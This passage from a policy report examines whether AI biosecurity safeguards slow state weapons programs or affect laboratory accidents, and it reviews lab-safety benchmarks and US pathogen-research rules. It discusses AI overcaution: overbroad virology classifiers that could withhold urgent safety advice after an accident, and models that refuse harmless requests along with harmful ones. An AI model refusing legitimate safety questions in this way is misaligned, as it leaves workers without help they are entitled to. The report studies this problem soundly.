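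If it gets harder to identify who released a virus, resilience loses less of its effectiveness than punishment does, because a vaccine works whoever the attacker is. But a country that recovers quickly may still lose many people first, and an attacker who expects never to be identified risks little by trying.

A stronger treaty would address state programs, but one is unlikely. The United States held no discussions with Russia or Iran about their compliance in 2024, and the workshop's participants wanted to supplement the treaty with other arrangements, not replace it. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States and China share an interest in managing the biological risks of open-weight models. Cooperating on those risks looks more achievable than inspecting each other's military laboratories, because neither government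 gains if a terrorist obtains a biological weapon, but it would do little about the weapons either government might build for itself.

### Measuring a delay

A safeguard can slow a state program by no more than the advantage the best protected model has over the best one the program can get elsewhere. Suppose a project would take five years without AI, and an unrestricted closed model would cut that by 20% while an open model would cut it by 15%. Blocking the closed model would then delay the project by three months. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by giving teams of experienced biologists the same long project on a safe organism, some with an unrestricted closed model and some with the best open one, and comparing how long they take. If the teams finished at about the same time, refusals and classifiers could not be slowing a state by much. A large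 difference would mean that classifiers and protection against theft are more valuable than they now appear.

AI companies already have some evidence of what state-linked projects do after their accounts are banned. The companies could report how long a project stops, how often it returns and whether its questions get simpler when it moves to a weaker model. If several companies repeated Anthropic's 30-day review every few months, using the same method, the results would show whether activity was falling or only moving between services.

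Governments would have to determine whether any of these projects serves a weapons program. The joint teams that Hersman and Nelson propose could compare the companies' lists with the institutes that governments already suspect. If none of the suspected institutes appeared, their staff might be using domestic models, hiding their use well or working without AI, and the safeguards would be making little difference to them. If some did appear, and intelligence showed that their experiments stalled after the accounts closed, that would be the first good evidence that a chatbot safeguard had slowed a state's weapons program. The public might learn of it only from a defector, which is how it learned much of what it knows about Biopreparat.

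## What the safeguards do about accidental releases from laboratories

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, in one of the deadliest known escapes of a pathogen. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. Nobody meant to release the spores, so a safeguard that looks for malicious intent would have had nothing to detect. Refusals, classifiers and limits on model weights can affect accidents only indirectly, by changing which experiments people attempt and what safety advice they get.

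### The record since 2000

SARS escaped from laboratories three times in the year after the 2003 epidemic. One person fell ill in Singapore in August 2003 and another in Taiwan that December. The third escape, from a Beijing institute in April 2004, led to 11 cases and 747 exposures. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) attributes all three to procedural errors, a category that includes poor training, bad technique and the wrong protective equipment.

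A review of published reports found 309 infections among people working or studying in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Half the infections involved Typhimurium, a common type of *Salmonella*, and 109 came from a single outbreak linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories. Most escapes made nobody ill. But a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from livestock. That one escape caused about 34 times as many infections as the review found among laboratory workers and students, so the number of accidents is a poor measure of the harm they do.

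The true number of accidents is certainly higher. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, which discusses the same review, points out that few countries require laboratories to report them. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects American reporting more than the safety of American laboratories. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 infections, over four times as many as the modern review. Safety has improved since then, but surveys also find cases that nobody would publish. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three more years are unlikely to explain the increase from 309, so the total seems to depend heavily on how researchers search.

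The causes are uncertain too. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of infections to procedural errors, but 150 of the roughly 214 infections in that group were Typhimurium. Without Typhimurium infections, the share falls to about 41%. Dhawan and colleagues conclude that most causes are unknown or under-reported.

Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 began with infected animals or with a laboratory incident in Wuhan, and Nextgov reported in July 2026 that American lawmakers were still arguing about it.

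### Why a search for intent misses an accident

A misuse classifier is designed to distinguish attackers from legitimate scientists. This distinction doesn't help identify requests that will lead to an accident, because the user is sincere, the request is legitimate, and the failure happens later in the laboratory.

If a worker at the Lanzhou factory had asked a chatbot about disinfectants, the question would have both looked and been harmless, and a good answer might have prevented the outbreak. US military laboratories shipped live anthrax because they had not fully killed the samples, and any question about that step would have been about making bacteria safe.

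According to Batalis, refusals could help by deterring people who do not realize that they are asking for something harmful. A hobbyist might take a refusal as a warning, particularly if the model explained the danger, but a professional who already handles the pathogen would learn nothing from it.

Keeping model weights private does even less to prevent accidental releases from laboratories, though it lets a developer correct bad safety advice for every user at once. Downloaded copies of an open model would keep producing the bad advice.

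### More people, faster research and robots

AI could cause more accidents by encouraging more people to try laboratory work. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) quotes Paromita Pain, a media scholar at the University of Nevada, Reno, who compares giving untrained people this information to "letting loose teenagers in the lab". Pain is not a biosafety specialist, but GovAI has made a similar argument about hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories. Gross also reports an estimate by the nonprofit CivAI that AI raised the number of people able to recreate a virus such as polio from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025.

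Active Site's trial gives reason to doubt that AI had made so many people capable by then. An attacker who cannot finish making a pathogen has no weapon, but an unfinished project can still cause an accident, because a hobbyist who fails at the last step may already have handled something infectious. So even if current models rarely help novices finish a project, they could still raise the number of accidents by making people confident enough to start.

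Professionals could also do more of the riskiest work. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to study how it might cause a pandemic. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the researchers in two of Anthropic's five biology cases wanted help with such work. A mistake with an enhanced virus could do far more harm than the same mistake with a natural one, so speeding up this research would raise the risk even if laboratory workers made no more mistakes than before.

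Automation could raise or lower the risk. Robots can take over tasks that expose people to pathogens. In the review by Blacksell and colleagues, needlestick injuries caused about 7% of infections and two of the eight deaths. But when an AI system plans an experiment and a robot carries it out, nobody may notice a bad decision before it causes a spill. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on AI-run laboratories, argues for building safety limits into the laboratory's control system, because models working unsupervised often fail to identify hazards.

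A model that could reliably spot laboratory hazards would be a useful extra check. It could remind a tired technician of a missed step, or answer a question that a new student is embarrassed to ask. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), a study supported by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explores using models that interpret images to watch for hazards. Such help would prevent more accidents than bad advice causes only if the models are good enough.

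### How good the safety advice is

The first large test of AI models on laboratory safety found them unreliable. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The best model answered almost 87% of the text-only questions correctly, but none scored above 70% on identifying the hazards in a scenario without a list of options.

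The models did worst on problems caused by improper operation, the kind of mistake behind many of the known infections. On average, they scored 53% on these problems, compared with 70% on the most common hazards. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% already used language models regularly to help design experiments, and over 30% had at least moderate trust in the suggestions.

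Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) made the test more realistic in *LABSHIELD*. They placed a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, then asked models to identify the dangers and plan a safe response. *LabOPBench* (October 2026) tests models on laboratory decisions more broadly and includes 21 questions about experiment safety. The table shows results from all three tests. LabOPBench reports two scores for each model.

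| Test | Model | Score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only (2024) | GPT-4o | 86.6% | |
| Identifying hazards in a written scenario (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% | |
| Multiple choice about camera images (March 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 92.0% |
| Open questions about camera images (March 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 87.3% |
| Experiment safety (October 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 42.9% and 50.8% | |

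The scores cannot show whether models are improving, because each test has different questions. Comparisons within each of the first two tests are more informative. Models did much worse when they had to find the danger themselves, as a person working in a laboratory must. Humans also did worse on the open questions about camera images, but their score fell by only about five points, while GPT-5.2's fell by almost 23.

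The 2024 results also show that a high score can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini came first at identifying hazards partly because it listed so many. When every model had to name the same number, the larger GPT-4o did better. A long list might be thorough, but a hurried reader could miss the most important hazard on it.

These tests are only indirect evidence about escaped pathogens, because many of the questions concern chemicals, electricity or equipment, and models did better on biology scenarios than on chemistry in 2024. The LabOPBench safety score, based on 21 questions, has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. None of the three sets of results covers the strongest models of late 2026. Until someone tests those models, a laboratory has good reason to use a chatbot as an extra check, but little reason to replace a biosafety officer with one.

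### When a block prevents an accident, and when it might cause one

A classifier that blocks help with enhanced pathogens could also prevent some accidents, because a virus can't escape from a project that never starts. The difficulty of judging intent doesn't matter for accidents, since a rule against a dangerous experiment applies to malicious and careless scientists alike. This is the best argument that safeguards designed to stop attackers also protect against accidents.

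The benefit is probably small, though, because a block removes only the model's help. The scientist still has the laboratory and the funding. The chikungunya group in Anthropic's cases moved its questions to other companies' models. The record also suggests that enhanced pathogens have not been the main problem. Blacksell and colleagues list 16 escapes, including anthrax, SARS, polio and foot-and-mouth disease, and describe none of the pathogens as deliberately enhanced. Blocking gain-of-function work would not have prevented a release caused by expired disinfectant.

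An overbroad block could make accidents more likely by withholding safety advice. A person who has just pricked a finger while handling a virus may need urgent advice, and the question would contain many of the words that a misuse classifier flags. Claude Fable 5's restrictions cover virology as a whole, so a question about handling a virus safely could trigger them. The user would then get an answer from a weaker model, which is better than a refusal.

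Developers could reduce this problem by drawing narrower boundaries. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind SecureBio's refusal test, divides 542 questions into three groups. Models should refuse to answer 249 for the general public because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should answer them for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless or only sound dangerous, and models should always answer them. Some questions are urgent or ask for health advice, so the test could easily include more questions about laboratory accidents.

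Marshall and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which the models that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that measures only how many dangerous questions its model refuses could therefore make the model less useful to a biosafety officer without noticing.

### Accidents in the rules for AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is unusual in mentioning accidents. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These providers must always assess four risks, according to CSET, the Georgetown center that published Batalis's brief. The code defines one as enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents", but the examples that follow are mostly about malicious actors, weapons and dangerous materials. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*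 (2025) notes that the code's broader list of risks to consider also includes major accidents.

Company thresholds, by contrast, mainly cover help with weapons, so a model that gave dangerously bad advice about containing a virus could pass every company test of biological risk.

The difference in wording could matter, because a company that took the word "accidents" seriously would have to test whether its model gives safe advice as well as whether it helps build weapons. The two tests could conflict, since a model that refused every question about pathogens would do very well on the weapons test but badly on the safe-advice test.

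### The US ban on funding dangerous experiments

American policy on gain-of-function research deals with accidents more directly than AI safeguards do, by restricting the experiments. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. At the signing, Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), warned that such research "might leak out by accident even and cause a pandemic" (Reason, 2025).

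According to a University of Maine summary, NIH told researchers in June 2025 that in the meantime it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. The replacement policy came almost eleven months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on July 28, 2026, bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Research that might produce such a result can still get funding if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban. Scientists who unexpectedly find that their work may fall under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

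Purely computational research is exempt from the policy unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A scientist may use AI to design a new pathogen, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. This exemption is easier to defend for accidents than for misuse, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but someone else could build it if it is published.

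The ban also has gaps because it covers only federally funded work, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded projects of this kind, but a company with no federal funding does not have to. The ban's scope is also not always clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording could complicate the rules. An AI company that used the same definition for its classifier would have the same difficulty.

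The policy set an October 2026 deadline for the review body and a November deadline for agencies' guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until the agency's own requirements are in place. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees.

### Counting accidents well enough to see a change

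Nobody can yet tell whether AI is making laboratories safer or more dangerous, because hardly anyone counts accidents consistently. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) could improve the counting in the United States by extending biosafety rules written for genetic engineering to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards. The policy would apply to any institution with NIH funding, including its privately funded research. Comments closed on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

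At present, outsiders have to file a Freedom of Information Act request to see incident reports sent to NIH. Under the new rules, institutions would have to use a standard template and post every incident report on a public website, including reports of minor incidents, which they would no longer have to send to NIH (NIH, 2026).

Records of minor incidents, such as spills and needlesticks, could be the most useful for detecting whether AI makes accidents more common, because minor incidents happen more often than infections. In a hypothetical example, two in every 1,000 laboratory workers catch an infection at work each year, and AI raises that to three. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 40,000 worker-years of records with AI and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If spills and needlesticks were 20 times as common as infections and rose by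 the same proportion, researchers would need only about 2,000 worker-years in each group. They would still have to check that more reports meant more incidents, not just more honest reporting.

The template would also need questions about whether anyone used an AI model to plan or run the work, which model they used, and whether its advice contributed to the incident or helped contain it. The answers could not show whether AI raises the risk without a record of how much laboratories use it when nothing goes wrong. Laboratories could collect this data with a short yearly staff survey.

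An experiment would give a clearer answer sooner. If Active Site repeated its trial with harmless materials, a safety officer who did not know which participants had AI could count spills, skipped steps and missing protective equipment. A similar trial could test experienced biologists, who might trust a model more or less than beginners do. To measure the effect of blocks, biosafety officers could compile several hundred real questions from staff, including urgent ones, and put them to models with and without classifiers. Developers could then see how often a safeguard meant to stop attackers leaves a worker without an answer after an accident.
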